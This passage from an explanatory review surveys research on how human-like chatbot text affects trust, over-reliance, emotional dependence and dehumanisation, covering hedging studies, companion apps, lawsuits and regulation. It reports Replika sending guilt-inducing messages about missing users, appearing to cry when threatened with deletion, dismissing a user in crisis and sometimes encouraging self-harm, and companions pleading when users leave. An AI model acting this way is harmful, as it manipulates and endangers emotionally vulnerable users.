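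| Quality raised from minimal to maximal | Change in trust | Change in human-likeness |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | +2.3 | No reliable change |
| Warmth | +0.6 | +1.3 |
| Working out the user's state of mind | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| Sharing the user's feelings | No reliable change | +0.5 |

Competence had by far the largest effect on trust but no reliable effect on human-likeness. Much of that trust may have been deserved, since it is sensible to trust a capable chatbot more than an incoherent one. The effect of warmth is more worrying because a friendlier tone is no reason to believe an answer. But that effect was about a quarter as large as the effect of competence, and maximal warmth earned no more trust than medium warmth. Kadambi and colleagues did not test whether participants accepted wrong answers, so the results concern trust and not over-reliance.

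Critics often assume that human-like text makes users imagine a mind, and that imagining a mind makes them accept advice. Colombatto and colleagues tested the second assumption with 410 US adults. Participants judged which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could then change their own. The advice actually came from earlier participants and was right 62% of the time. Participants also rated how conscious ChatGPT was and how capable it was of 20 mental states, such as planning and guilt.

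People who thought ChatGPT was more conscious were no more likely to take its advice. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.10), and the researchers found strong evidence against a positive one. People who thought it had more feelings also took somewhat less advice, while those who thought it was more intelligent took much more. This fits the results on competence. The study does not show that beliefs about ChatGPT's mind caused the choices. It also did not test human-like wording, because the advice was only the name of a country.

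Participants who thought ChatGPT was more conscious said they trusted its advice more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they did not take more of its advice in the task. Researchers who used only a questionnaire could therefore conclude that attributing a mind to a chatbot leads to over-reliance, even when people's choices show no sign of it.

Studies may disagree about warmth partly because some measured ratings and others measured choices. Warmth increased trust ratings in Kadambi and colleagues' study, but greetings barely changed people's choices in the trivia game, and human-like design made practically no difference to choices in the six-country experiment. Ratings are easy to influence because a wrong rating has no consequences for the person giving it. The studies also created warmth in different ways, and a brief greeting is much weaker than a whole conversation in a friendly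 tone. An experiment that varied tone throughout a conversation and counted the wrong answers people accepted would help to resolve the disagreement.

### Why "I'm not sure" can make people more careful

Kim and colleagues counted participants' wrong answers in a test of phrases that express doubt. They recruited 404 people in the United States to answer eight yes-or-no medical questions, using any sources they liked. Three groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. For one group, half the answers opened with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and for another, half opened with an impersonal one, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The third group saw no hedges, and a fourth group had no AI system.

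First-person hedges reduced people's agreement with the AI system from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised the accuracy of their final answers from 63.9% to 72.8%. With impersonal hedges, accuracy was 67.9%, which did not differ reliably from the 63.9% without hedges.

| Answers that people saw | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Group that saw no hedges | 67% | 12% |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 56% | 8% |
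| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 48% | 11% |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 67% | 5% |
| Impersonal group, answers with a hedge | 52% | 17% |

Both kinds of hedge made people accept fewer wrong answers and reject more right ones. Kim and colleagues conclude that the first-person form works better, but this is uncertain because the two hedged groups did not differ reliably in agreement or accuracy, and the impersonal hedge made a larger difference on the answers where it appeared.

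"I'm not sure, but" sounds like a person, but it also warns that the answer may be wrong, as DeVrio and colleagues noted of hedges. That warning gives readers a reason to check, which probably explains why human-like text did not increase over-reliance here. Most participants seem to have taken the phrase as a warning. Of the 186 who saw hedges, 102 thought the AI system had been unable to answer the question properly, for instance because it had found conflicting information. Only a few suspected motives such as wanting "to appear more human". People in the hedged groups also did not rate the system as more human-like than the others did.

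*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) compares many phrases and supports this explanation. Confidence accounted for almost all of the variation in how often people relied on an answer. With first-person phrases, people relied on answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time and on answers that began "I am certain it's" 96% of the time. Removing the "I" made little difference. The figures were 4% for "It's impossible to say for sure, maybe it's" and 92% for "With high certainty it's".

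Less human-like wording can sometimes be riskier. Zhou and colleagues note that people rarely override a plain statement such as "The answer is", which contains no "I", warmth or doubt. Some participants in the editing study deleted "maybe" from factual statements. This may well make a chatbot seem less human, but it would probably also make people more likely to accept its mistakes.

In the medical experiment, the researchers placed hedges at random, and the hedges still helped because the AI system was wrong half the time. Most chatbots people use today are right much more often on ordinary questions. If the exploratory figures carried over to a chatbot that was right nine times in ten, hedging every answer would lower users' accuracy by about two percentage points with the first-person wording and nine with the impersonal one, because people would reject too many correct answers. A useful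 chatbot would hedge only when it was likely to be wrong, but Kim and colleagues cite research showing that the models of the time often expressed too much confidence.

Hedging can also change how people read a chatbot's other answers. In another of the trivia experiments, one agent usually sounded certain and the other usually sounded doubtful. People relied on moderately confident phrases about five percentage points more often when they came from the doubtful agent, apparently because a phrase like "I'm pretty sure" is more reassuring from someone who is usually unsure. In the medical experiment, by contrast, people who saw first-person hedges also accepted fewer of the wrong answers that had no hedge, perhaps because the hedges made them more careful in general. The difference might also be due to chance.

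Companies have a commercial reason to keep expressions of doubt out of their products' answers. First-person hedges most clearly improved people's own answers, but people who saw them were less keen to use the search engine again, averaging 2.91 on a five-point scale compared with 3.25 in the group without hedges.

What people hear about chatbots may affect how carefully they read the answers. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 470 people watched either no video or a video of about five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Those who saw the companion video thought the models had greater mental capacities, such as having intentions. In a second experiment with 604 people, those who saw the machine video were less likely to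 rely on self-contradictory answers. This suggests that a short explanation of how chatbots work can help people notice some bad answers. It would help less with wrong answers that are consistent, and Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which people were much better at noticing inconsistency than error.

### Loss of skill

In the medical experiment, having access to an AI system had a larger effect than how its answers were worded. On the questions the system got wrong, people without it were right 65% of the time, compared with 33% for people who saw its unhedged answers. Even the groups that saw hedged answers did worse on these questions than people without the system. People who saw unhedged answers did their own internet search for only 19% of their answers, compared with 93% for people without the system.

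People who stop checking answers for long enough may become worse at checking them. Many of the Americans Pew surveyed feared this kind of loss. Loss of skill and over-reliance can occur separately. A student who copies only correct solutions accepts no wrong answers but may learn nothing, while someone who believes a chatbot's false claim about a medicine has over-relied on it without losing any ability.

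A chatbot's effect on learning may depend on what people ask it to do. Educators Technology (2026), a website for teachers, reports a finding by Liu and colleagues that how students use AI predicts how much they learn, but whether they use it does not. For example, a student might ask for a hint after trying a problem, or for the finished solution. This pattern alone would not prove that how students use AI affects their learning, because students who are already struggling may be more likely to ask for solutions.

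People can rely too much on a chatbot even if its text is not human-like. A program that writes correct essays lets a student avoid practice whether its tone is friendly or impersonal. A pleasant tone could still contribute indirectly if it led people to consult a chatbot more often or to hand over work they would otherwise have done themselves. It could also help, for instance if a chatbot tutor's patient, encouraging tone kept a student working on a problem for longer.

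The experiments on "I", greetings and hedges cannot show which effect is stronger, because they measured people's reactions while the chatbot was available. To find out, researchers could give people either a warm or an impersonal chatbot with equally accurate answers, let them use it for several months, and then test what they could do without it.

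## Emotional dependence on a chatbot

People can rely on a chatbot for comfort or company whether or not they trust its answers. This reliance becomes emotional dependence when they need the chatbot so much that using it harms them or they become distressed when they stop.

People can use a chatbot often without depending on it. Someone may chat with a companion app every evening for fun and hardly notice when it is down for a week. A person who feels calmer after describing a bad day to a chatbot may have found ordinary comfort, as they might by writing a diary. Attachment is closer to dependence, because an attached user cares about one particular chatbot and would be sorry to lose it. But people are also attached to friends and pets without coming to harm. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) summarises a five-week study in which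 researchers encouraged 89 people to have social and emotional conversations with a chatbot every day. The participants became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it.

### Users who felt that Replika needed them

*Too human and not human enough* (Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea of emotional dependence to posts on r/Replika, a Reddit forum for users of the companion chatbot. The idea comes from research on couples, where it describes people who cling to a partner even though the relationship makes them unhappy. The researchers searched posts from 2017 to April 2021 for words related to mental health, such as "lonely", "therapist" and "panic attack". They removed duplicates, empty posts and off-topic posts, which left 582 posts from 500 accounts.

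The researchers used grounded theory, which builds categories from the material instead of testing a preset hypothesis. Two of them labelled what happened in 90 posts, then turned the labels into broader codes, such as "Missing Replika" and "Replika making threats". One researcher applied the codes to every post, while two others coded samples independently and met with her each week to settle disagreements.

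Negative experiences appeared in 218 posts and positive ones in 144, and some posts described both. These figures do not measure how common harm is among Replika users, because the search picked out people writing about mental health.

According to Laestadius and colleagues, dependence developed when users needed support, Replika provided some, and its text made it seem to need them in return. Most of the lonely users said they had been lonely before they tried Replika. Some got real help from it, including a suicidal user who called it a "lifeline". The company, Luka, encouraged the impression of a caring friend by advertising that Replika "genuinely cares about you".

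This dependence differs from a habit of checking social media because the users felt needed. Replika often produced messages about feeling lonely and missing the user. One person felt guilty about not chatting enough and imagined the chatbot sitting by her phone, waiting. Another reported that Replika "began to cry" when told of a plan to delete it. A third felt "extreme guilt" for having "raised" a depressed Replika through their own negative remarks, but could not delete it because it was their best friend. Akbulut and colleagues later listed this kind of guilt as a possible harm of human-like assistants, and these posts show that some users had already experienced it.

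The paper's title describes two problems with Replika. The chatbot was too human when it expressed needs and moods that users felt they had to look after, and some users compared it to a "clingy" or abusive partner. It was not human enough when users needed help. It called one person in crisis "boring", changed the subject on others and in some screenshots encouraged self-harm or suicide. Casual users could laugh at such replies or delete the app, but a dependent user might have nobody else to turn to. Plainer wording would have spared users guilt about the chatbot's needs, but it would not have made the dangerous replies safe.

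Most of the posts capture a single point in time, so they cannot show how anyone's dependence developed. Replika also ran on an early language model combined with scripted dialogue, and newer systems may respond better in a crisis.

*My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a more recent analysis of 1,506 posts from a Reddit forum for people with AI partners, found less distress. Emotional dependency or addiction was mentioned in 9.5% of posts, about 1% described replacing human relationships with an AI companion, and 71% mentioned no harm. These posts were not chosen for their connection to mental health, which probably explains much of the difference. People may also be reluctant to describe harm on a forum that celebrates such relationships.

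### Heavy users of ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week randomised trial that tested whether using a chatbot makes people dependent on it, which forum posts cannot show. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal conversations, non-personal conversations or a free choice of subject. One personal prompt was a request for help reflecting on what the participant was grateful for, and one non-personal prompt was about remote work and productivity.

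The researchers measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic (compulsive or unhealthy) use. Only the first two comparisons in the table were randomised.

| What differed between participants | Who decided it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Text, neutral voice or engaging voice | The researchers, at random | No significant effect on any of the four outcomes |
| Personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations | The researchers, at random | No significant effect on any of the four outcomes |
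| Amount of use | The participants | People who used ChatGPT more had worse outcomes |
| Trust in the chatbot and social attraction to it | The participants | People with more of either had more dependence and problematic use |

The link with heavy use has at least two possible explanations. Long hours with ChatGPT may make people lonelier and more dependent, or people who are already lonely may spend more time with it. The trial cannot separate these explanations, because participants chose how much to use ChatGPT beyond the minimum.

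In March 2025, OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT*, an earlier account of the trial, reported that voice was associated with better well-being in brief use and worse outcomes in prolonged daily use. It also linked personal conversations to more loneliness but less dependence. Some of these results came from comparing people with similar amounts of use, which weakens the benefit of randomisation because a pleasant voice may itself lead people to use ChatGPT more. The paper's current abstract reports no significant effects from the assigned conditions, so the earlier claims should carry little weight.

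The trial is also a weak test of the worry about human-like text. The researchers varied voice and subject, but did not compare ordinary ChatGPT text with a version that left out expressions of sympathy and the word "I". Guingrich and Graziano note that participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less over the month, but without a comparison group that used no chatbot, nobody can tell whether ChatGPT was responsible.

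OpenAI's companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), examined everyday use by running automatic classifiers over more than three million conversations. These classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories, used a language model to answer questions such as whether a reply used a pet name or whether the user was seeking support. The researchers also followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode for three months. A heavy user was anyone who had been among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on any day.

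Most conversations contained no emotional cues, and a small group of heavy users had a disproportionate share of those that did. In a survey with 4,076 replies, heavy users were slightly more likely than other voice users to consider ChatGPT a friend and to find it more comfortable than talking face to face. In both groups, only a minority held each view. Researchers would therefore learn little about the people at greatest risk from an average across all users.

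The two studies also show that comparing people who chose different ways of using a chatbot can be misleading. In everyday use, most kinds of emotional cue appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. In the trial, which randomly assigned people to voice or text, text users showed more emotional cues per message. One likely reason for the difference is that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice.

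### Whether human-like text causes dependence

A direct test would give people chatbots that differ only in how human-like their text is, then follow the users for months. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of five versions of Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

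The versions ranged from cold and formal to very warm and "relationship-seeking". The researchers found a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanied relationship-seeking text, and created each version by adding or subtracting a fixed amount of this pattern as the model wrote. This let them control how warm each version was, and participants could not easily change the warmth by telling the chatbot to behave differently.

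| Outcome | Relationship-seeking versions compared with relationship-avoiding ones |
|---|---|
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 points higher out of 100 |
| Feeling connected and understood | 10.3 points higher |
| Relying on the chatbot, for instance by acting on its advice | 2.7 points higher |
| Comfort with sharing personal information | 2.5 points higher |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 points higher |
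| Emotional health (depression, anxiety and well-being) | No detectable difference |
| Social health (loneliness and social connection) | No detectable difference |

Relationship-seeking text therefore increased attachment without improving people's health. It also became less appealing with time. Participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the others in the first session, but only four points more engaging by the twentieth. Companies that train their models on people's first reactions would overestimate how much users will like a warm chatbot a month later.

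Moderately warm versions produced the most attachment, while the warmest put some people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer models were more relationship-seeking. The typical 2025 model scored about 0.3 on a scale where attachment peaked at 0.5. If this trend has continued, models released since then may be closer to that peak.

The researchers tracked how each person's feelings changed to look for signs of dependence. About 23% became sadder about conversations ending while coming to like the chatbot less, a pattern the researchers call "dependency formation". For every 23 people who got a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more person showed this pattern. It was about one more for every 11 people when those with the relationship-seeking chatbot also had emotional conversations and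 those with the relationship-avoiding one had political conversations.

"Dependency" is a strong word for this pattern, which is based on how two ratings changed over a month and doesn't require that the person was harmed. The average rise in sadness came mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Some may have felt mild regret, as people do at the end of a holiday. But some addictions also develop with people wanting something more while enjoying it less, so it would be worth following people who show this pattern for longer.

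The trial also cannot show which part of the text caused the attachment. The relationship-seeking versions used human-like cues, such as humour, simulated emotion and claims of lived experience. They also took steps to build a relationship, such as gradually revealing more about themselves and signalling that they cared about the user. A developer could remove the claims of lived experience and keep the signals of care, but it is unclear whether that would reduce attachment.

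Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika, a companion app, or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days, and 155 finished. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. Among those who answered a follow-up survey four weeks later, 22% of the Replika group had kept using the app, compared with 62% of the word game group who had kept playing. Replika was not very habit-forming for people assigned to use it, but people who seek out a companion may respond differently.

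In the same experiment, participants' loneliness at the start was unrelated to how human Replika later seemed to them, but those with a stronger wish for company tended to see it as more human (a correlation of 0.40). A person can be lonely without wanting to talk to anyone, which may explain the difference.

### Whether chatbots relieve loneliness or increase it

Loneliness could be a cause or an effect of using companion chatbots. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia four times over a year. When people increased their social use of chatbots, they later reported more emotional isolation, which the researchers measured with a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots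 more, but using chatbots did not predict a loss of connection. 404 Media describes the effects on emotional isolation as small and similar in both directions.

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to fictional characters and other personas. They reached 439 of them again about a year later, when 108 of the 439 had stopped using the service. People who had used it intensively at the start tended to confide in it more a year later, and to use it more for companionship. Users with higher engagement at follow-up spent less time with people in person and had lower well-being.

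Sustained AI companionship was associated with lower well-being, but which came first is less clear than the word "predicts" in the paper's subtitle suggests. The researchers measured engagement, time with people and well-being in the same follow-up survey. Someone who had lost a partner that year could have been unhappy, seen fewer people and talked to Character.AI more because of the loss. The associations were also weak, and almost two-thirds of the original users did not answer the second survey.

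Experiments show more clearly how chatbots affect loneliness, but their results differ. Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* summarises research by De Freitas and colleagues in which AI companions eased loneliness as much as contact with a person did. beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* describes an experiment by Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) that compared daily conversations with a supportive chatbot and with a human peer. Only texting the peer, a randomly chosen stranger, had a significant effect on loneliness. Osmonbekov's *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (2026) reports on a four-week experiment with more than 12,000 French adults, in which talking to a chatbot seemed to leave people lonelier even if they felt better about the conversation.

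Some of these results may be compatible. A conversation with a chatbot can ease loneliness for an hour without changing whether somebody has friends to see at the weekend. That relief matters, especially to a person with no one to call, but it becomes a problem if it takes away their motivation to look for company.

Using a chatbot for ordinary tasks may also affect loneliness. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants and blocked more than thirty assistants on their browsers. They randomly assigned each person to stop for either one day or two weeks. About 84% of participants had mostly used ChatGPT for productivity, and a fifth had never used AI socially.

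People who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than the one-day group, by about a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people typically differ). They also met more people in person, and their working time did not differ significantly. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the experiment ended, although only 442 people answered the follow-up survey. Some participants said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have put to an AI system.

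The effect was small, and 42% of the two-week group's answers about social life described little or no change. Participants also knew which group they were in, so some may have made a special effort to see people. Even so, the result weakens the argument that human-like text must be to blame when chatbot users are lonely. A blunt, impersonal chatbot that answers every question could also give people fewer reasons to talk to one another.

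### When a companion changes or disappears

A company can change a companion chatbot's personality overnight or shut it down. Laestadius and colleagues saw more distraught posts whenever Replika had a major software update. The worst disruption they recorded came in late 2020, when users complained that Luka, Replika's developer, had moved features they relied on into a paid subscription. Some could not afford it and described losing a friend or partner, and a few mentioned self-harm. One user accused the developers of "lobotomizing" the friends of lonely people.

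In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, Replika's developer, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. Around the same time, Luka removed Replika's erotic role-play. Many users complained that their companions had become cold or seemed like strangers, and moderators of the Replika forum on Reddit posted suicide prevention information. In March, Luka restored the earlier version for people who had joined before February. A change that regulators might welcome as protection for vulnerable people had distressed some users who were already attached to their companions.

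General-purpose assistants can cause similar reactions. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, and users protested so strongly that it restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. Some described losing a friend, while others missed a tool that suited their creative work. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that share could be several hundred thousand people.

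Such protests do not show how many users were emotionally dependent, since people also complain when a company redesigns their work software. Grief is stronger evidence of attachment. One person quoted in *My Boyfriend is AI* "felt like a good friend had died" when a companion was gone. But people also grieve for friends they did not depend on, so to identify dependence, researchers would need to know whether the loss disrupted a person's life and for how long.

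Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide, alleging that he had become dependent on one of its chatbots. Other families also sued. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle several of the cases, so no court ruled in them on what had caused the deaths. Character.AI had already stopped users under 18 from having open-ended chats in late 2025, so some teenagers lost a companion. Such decisions could affect many teenagers, since Zhang and colleagues cite a survey in which about three-quarters of US teenagers had used an AI companion.

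Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, Futurism reported. According to TechSpot, 42 state attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats. In early December, Character.AI announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. It said the service would continue and the buyer would receive adults' data, but not the accounts or data of users under 18.

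The sale would spare adult users the sudden loss of their companions, but it would also give a new owner access to what those users had confided. Dependent users who disliked the buyer would find it harder to leave than people who had only tried the service, so dependence also weakens people's control over their privacy.

### Laws on companion chatbots

New York and California have passed laws specifically about companion chatbots. New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, requires companies to tell users that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. It also requires companies to have a procedure for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and directing users to crisis services.

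California's law, in force since January 2026, has similar rules on suicide and self-harm. It also requires companies to disclose that a chatbot is an AI system if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. When a company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue.

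These measures mainly address crises and mistaken beliefs about what the chatbot is, and do less about dependence itself. A person could rely on a companion chatbot for all their emotional support, knowing it was software, and never mention suicide. A three-hour timer would also miss somebody who turned to the chatbot for ten minutes at a time throughout the day.

Draft rules that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 addressed dependence more directly. Under the draft, providers could not design services with the goal of replacing human contact or encouraging addiction. They would have to intervene when users showed signs of extreme emotion or dependence, and remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use. Companion services would have to let users leave easily, which would rule out some of the pleading that De Freitas and colleagues observed when users said goodbye.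 Providers would also have to take measures such as giving advance notice before withdrawing a feature, which might have made the changes to Replika and GPT-4o easier for users.

Intervening to reduce dependence can intrude on users' privacy, because a provider has to monitor their emotions and habits to recognise it, often in their most private conversations. The provider may also mistake frequent use or ordinary comfort for dependence, since they can look similar in a chat log.

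### The dispute over reminders

Supporters of repeated reminders worry that users gradually forget what they are talking to. The trial by Kirk and colleagues gives this worry some support. After four weeks, people who used relationship-seeking versions rated AI 11 points higher out of 100 on how conscious it seemed than people who used relationship-avoiding versions. Their belief that AI really is conscious was also five points higher. A reminder might slow this change, and an interruption could give people a chance to stop.

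Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who both worked on the Replika study, have since argued in the journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that mandatory reminders that a chatbot is not human could do harm. Most attached users already know this. One Replika user acknowledged that "she's not real" but felt that they "really" loved each other. A reminder does not give such a person anyone else to talk to, and it may make them feel more alone when they are looking for comfort. Other users confide in a chatbot because it is not a person who might judge them, so a reminder could encourage them to reveal more.

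The argument is only against repeating the message, and a chatbot can be honest without doing so. In 2022, Laestadius and colleagues wrote that developers of mental health chatbots have an ethical duty to inform users that they are speaking with an AI agent. A clear statement at the start would meet that duty, as would a truthful answer whenever somebody asks.

The evidence on both sides is indirect. Kirk and colleagues did not test reminders, though one of their results suggests that a cold chatbot can make users feel worse. At the end of the month, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye to their chatbot. Among those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions. But a chatbot that is cold for a whole month is very different from a warm one that occasionally displays a factual notice. Researchers could settle the dispute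 by assigning regular companion users to frequent reminders, a single notice at the start or no reminders, and comparing their distress, chatbot use and contact with other people.

The wording and timing of a reminder probably matter too. "You have been chatting for three hours" may help a person who has lost track of time, while "I am not a person and cannot care about you" could be cruel in the middle of a crisis. Neither reminder helps much when a user feels guilty about leaving a Replika that sends messages about being lonely. Stopping those messages would probably help that user more.

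## Dehumanisation

Dehumanisation could also affect people who never use a chatbot, whereas dependence mainly harms its users. A participant in the editing study feared that human-like text undermines "the role of a human being", a phrase that could mean at least four things.

| What might happen | Example | Would less human-like text help? |
|---|---|---|
| Machines take over roles that people value | A care home uses a chatbot instead of a visitor | Only for roles that depend on warmth |
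| People come to seem machine-like | A customer treats a call centre worker like a program | Possibly |
| Sincere words lose their worth | "I'm so sorry" sounds automatic even from a friend | Yes, if machines are what wears the words out |
| People treat some groups as less human | Chatbots reinforce the idea that women should be servile | It could help or make things worse |

### What counts as dehumanisation

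The linguist Emily Bender offers a working definition in *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of ‘AI’* (2024). It has three parts, any one of which is enough:

- a state of mind in which someone fails to perceive another person as fully human
- an act that expresses this state of mind, or otherwise implies that someone is not fully human
- the experience of being the target of such acts, or of having one's human experience or rights denied

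Bender uses "fully human" to mean being entitled to all human rights, having an inner life and a point of view as much as anyone else, and being welcome as one's full self.

Under this definition, losing a role to a machine is not necessarily dehumanising. A company can replace a receptionist with a chatbot without thinking any less of the receptionist's humanity. Losing the job may still be serious, especially if it gave the receptionist a sense of purpose, but that is a different problem. The company would be dehumanising its customers if it then left them with nobody who could hear a complaint, because it would be treating them as if they had no point of view that mattered.

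Psychologists also use "dehumanisation" in other senses. Phillips, in *Normative Dehumanization and the Ordinary Concept of a True Human*, distinguishes seeing someone as less than human in the biological sense from seeing them as lacking any deep commitment to good moral values, as people do when they call a murderer a monster. The fear about chatbots is mostly that people will seem to have less of a mind, and particularly less feeling, which doesn't fit either sense very well.

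Bender describes six ways that developing and selling AI dehumanises people. Most have little to do with whether a chatbot apologises or says "I".

| Practice | Objection | Connection with chatbot text |
|---|---|---|
| The computational metaphor | Comparing brains with computers makes people seem simpler, and computers wiser, than they are | Partial: phrases such as "I think" encourage the comparison |
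| Digital physiognomy | Developers claim that software can detect criminality or sexual orientation from faces or voices | None |
| "Ground lies" | Developers treat carelessly collected data as a true picture of the world | Indirect: a model can repeat demeaning ideas in any tone |
| Irrelationality | Machines handle knowledge and decisions outside the human relationships that give them meaning | Partial: an impersonal style may make this worse |
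| Ghost work | Companies hide the people who label data and step in when software fails | Partial: a chatbot's "I" may help to hide them |
| The white racial frame | Designers make robots and assistants that look or sound white | Direct: it concerns the chatbot's style of speech |

The entry on irrelationality suggests a drawback of plainer text. In a 2026 lecture of the same name, Bender cites the argument that searching with chatbots cuts knowledge off from the people and places it came from, and promotes a "view from nowhere". A reply without "I", opinions or doubt would probably sound even more like one.

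The computational metaphor is the closest of the six to the fear that people will come to seem like machines. Bender helped coin the term "stochastic parrot" for a language model that strings words together by probability without reference to meaning. People now ask, "How do I know that you're not just a stochastic parrot?" Bender refuses to talk with anyone who won't take another person's humanity for granted. The question may often be a philosophical tease, but it implies that people have to prove they have minds. The lecture also quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who complained in 1985 that talking about machines as people leads to "talking about people in mechanistic terminology". His example was literature on computer-assisted learning that reduced education to something like training reflexes. In both cases the problem is how people talk about AI, and a chatbot's wording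 could at most encourage it.

### Whether machine sympathy cheapens human sympathy

Porra, Lacity and Parks (2019), in *Can Computer Based Human-Likeness Endanger Humanness?*, argue that machines should express feelings only after much more research on the consequences. Their argument has six steps:

1. Apologies, thanks and regrets are "expressives", statements whose purpose is to express what the speaker feels.
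2. An expressive is sincere only if the speaker has that feeling.
3. Computers have no feelings, so their expressives are never sincere.
4. Humanness develops over generations as people form bonds through shared feeling.
5. People bond with human-like machines as easily as with other people, and spend more and more time with them.
6. People may therefore become more like these machines, and lose some of their ability to bond through feeling.

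The first two steps come from speech act theory, which studies what people do with words. The philosopher John Searle distinguished expressives from four other kinds of speech act, including statements of fact and commitments. Porra and colleagues accept that a machine can perform those four properly. "A seat is reserved for you on flight 109" works if the seat is reserved, but an expressive such as "I regret that the item is not in stock" needs somebody who regrets it.

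The third step assumes that chatbots have no feelings, which is unsettled, but the argument needs only the weaker premise that nobody has good grounds for thinking the chatbot feels regret. The claim that a digital assistant is "lying" whenever it uses an expressive is harder to defend, because lying normally requires an intention to deceive, and some expressives, such as a call centre's apology for a delay, are little more than politeness.

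Porra and colleagues consider a similar objection about staff who read out feelings from a script. They reply that this may also endanger humanness if it happens often and for long enough, but that a person can abandon the script when a situation calls for a real response. That is a good reason to have people available for serious complaints and bereavements. Call centres were producing insincere regret on a large scale long before language models, so chatbots did not create the problem.

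The last three steps have much less support. They rest mainly on Porra's own theory of how human groups evolve. The evidence includes a fairly short study of school students bonding through laptops and the case of Marcos Rodríguez Pantoja, a boy who lived among wolves and later struggled to adjust to human society. Pantoja's difficulties suggest that growing up without people does lasting damage, but they are weak evidence about an adult who talks to a chatbot in the evening and to colleagues all day. Porra and colleagues describe several of the later steps only as "conceivable", including the idea that living with unfeeling machines could change people's bodies.

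Porra and colleagues raise a narrower version of this worry that doesn't depend on a theory of evolution. They ask what words people will have left for a sincere apology if machines say "I'm sorry" all day. Phrases can certainly lose their meaning through repeated use, as with "How do you do?", which is now mostly a greeting.

One objection is that novels and greeting cards also express feelings that nobody present has. The grief at a funeral in a novel is invented, and a stranger wrote the verse in a sympathy card for thousands of customers, yet centuries of fictional grief have not made real condolences worthless. A defender of the argument could answer that a card means something because a particular person chose, signed and sent it. The reader of a novel knows that the grief belongs to a character, whereas a chatbot offers the user sympathy for their own loss without anyone behind the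 message who means it.

The answer shows that a chatbot's sympathy differs from a card, but not that it makes other people's sympathy less valuable. If the borrowed words on a card have value because a person chose to send them, a person's "I'm so sorry" can still have value for the same reason, even after a chatbot has produced the phrase a million times. This argument is weaker when a friend sends a condolence letter that a chatbot drafted, because the recipient may no longer be able to tell how much thought went into it. Well-chosen words then become weaker evidence of care.

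People might also come to value human contact more. Sympathy from a chatbot is always available and takes the user almost no effort to get, while a friend who drives across town gives up an evening. As fluent text becomes easier to produce, people may look for care in things that are still hard to give, such as time, attention and shared memories. Many people still seem to care about human authorship, as suggested by the Pew respondents who said they would think less of a candidate for using AI to write a speech. However, valuing human contact more would be little comfort to someone who has no friends.

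For now, Porra and colleagues propose that machines disclose that their feelings are programmed and let users turn off emotional expressions. The second proposal is attractive even if their larger argument fails, because it would help people who find such expressions irritating without removing them for everyone else.

### Whether emotional AI makes people seem less human

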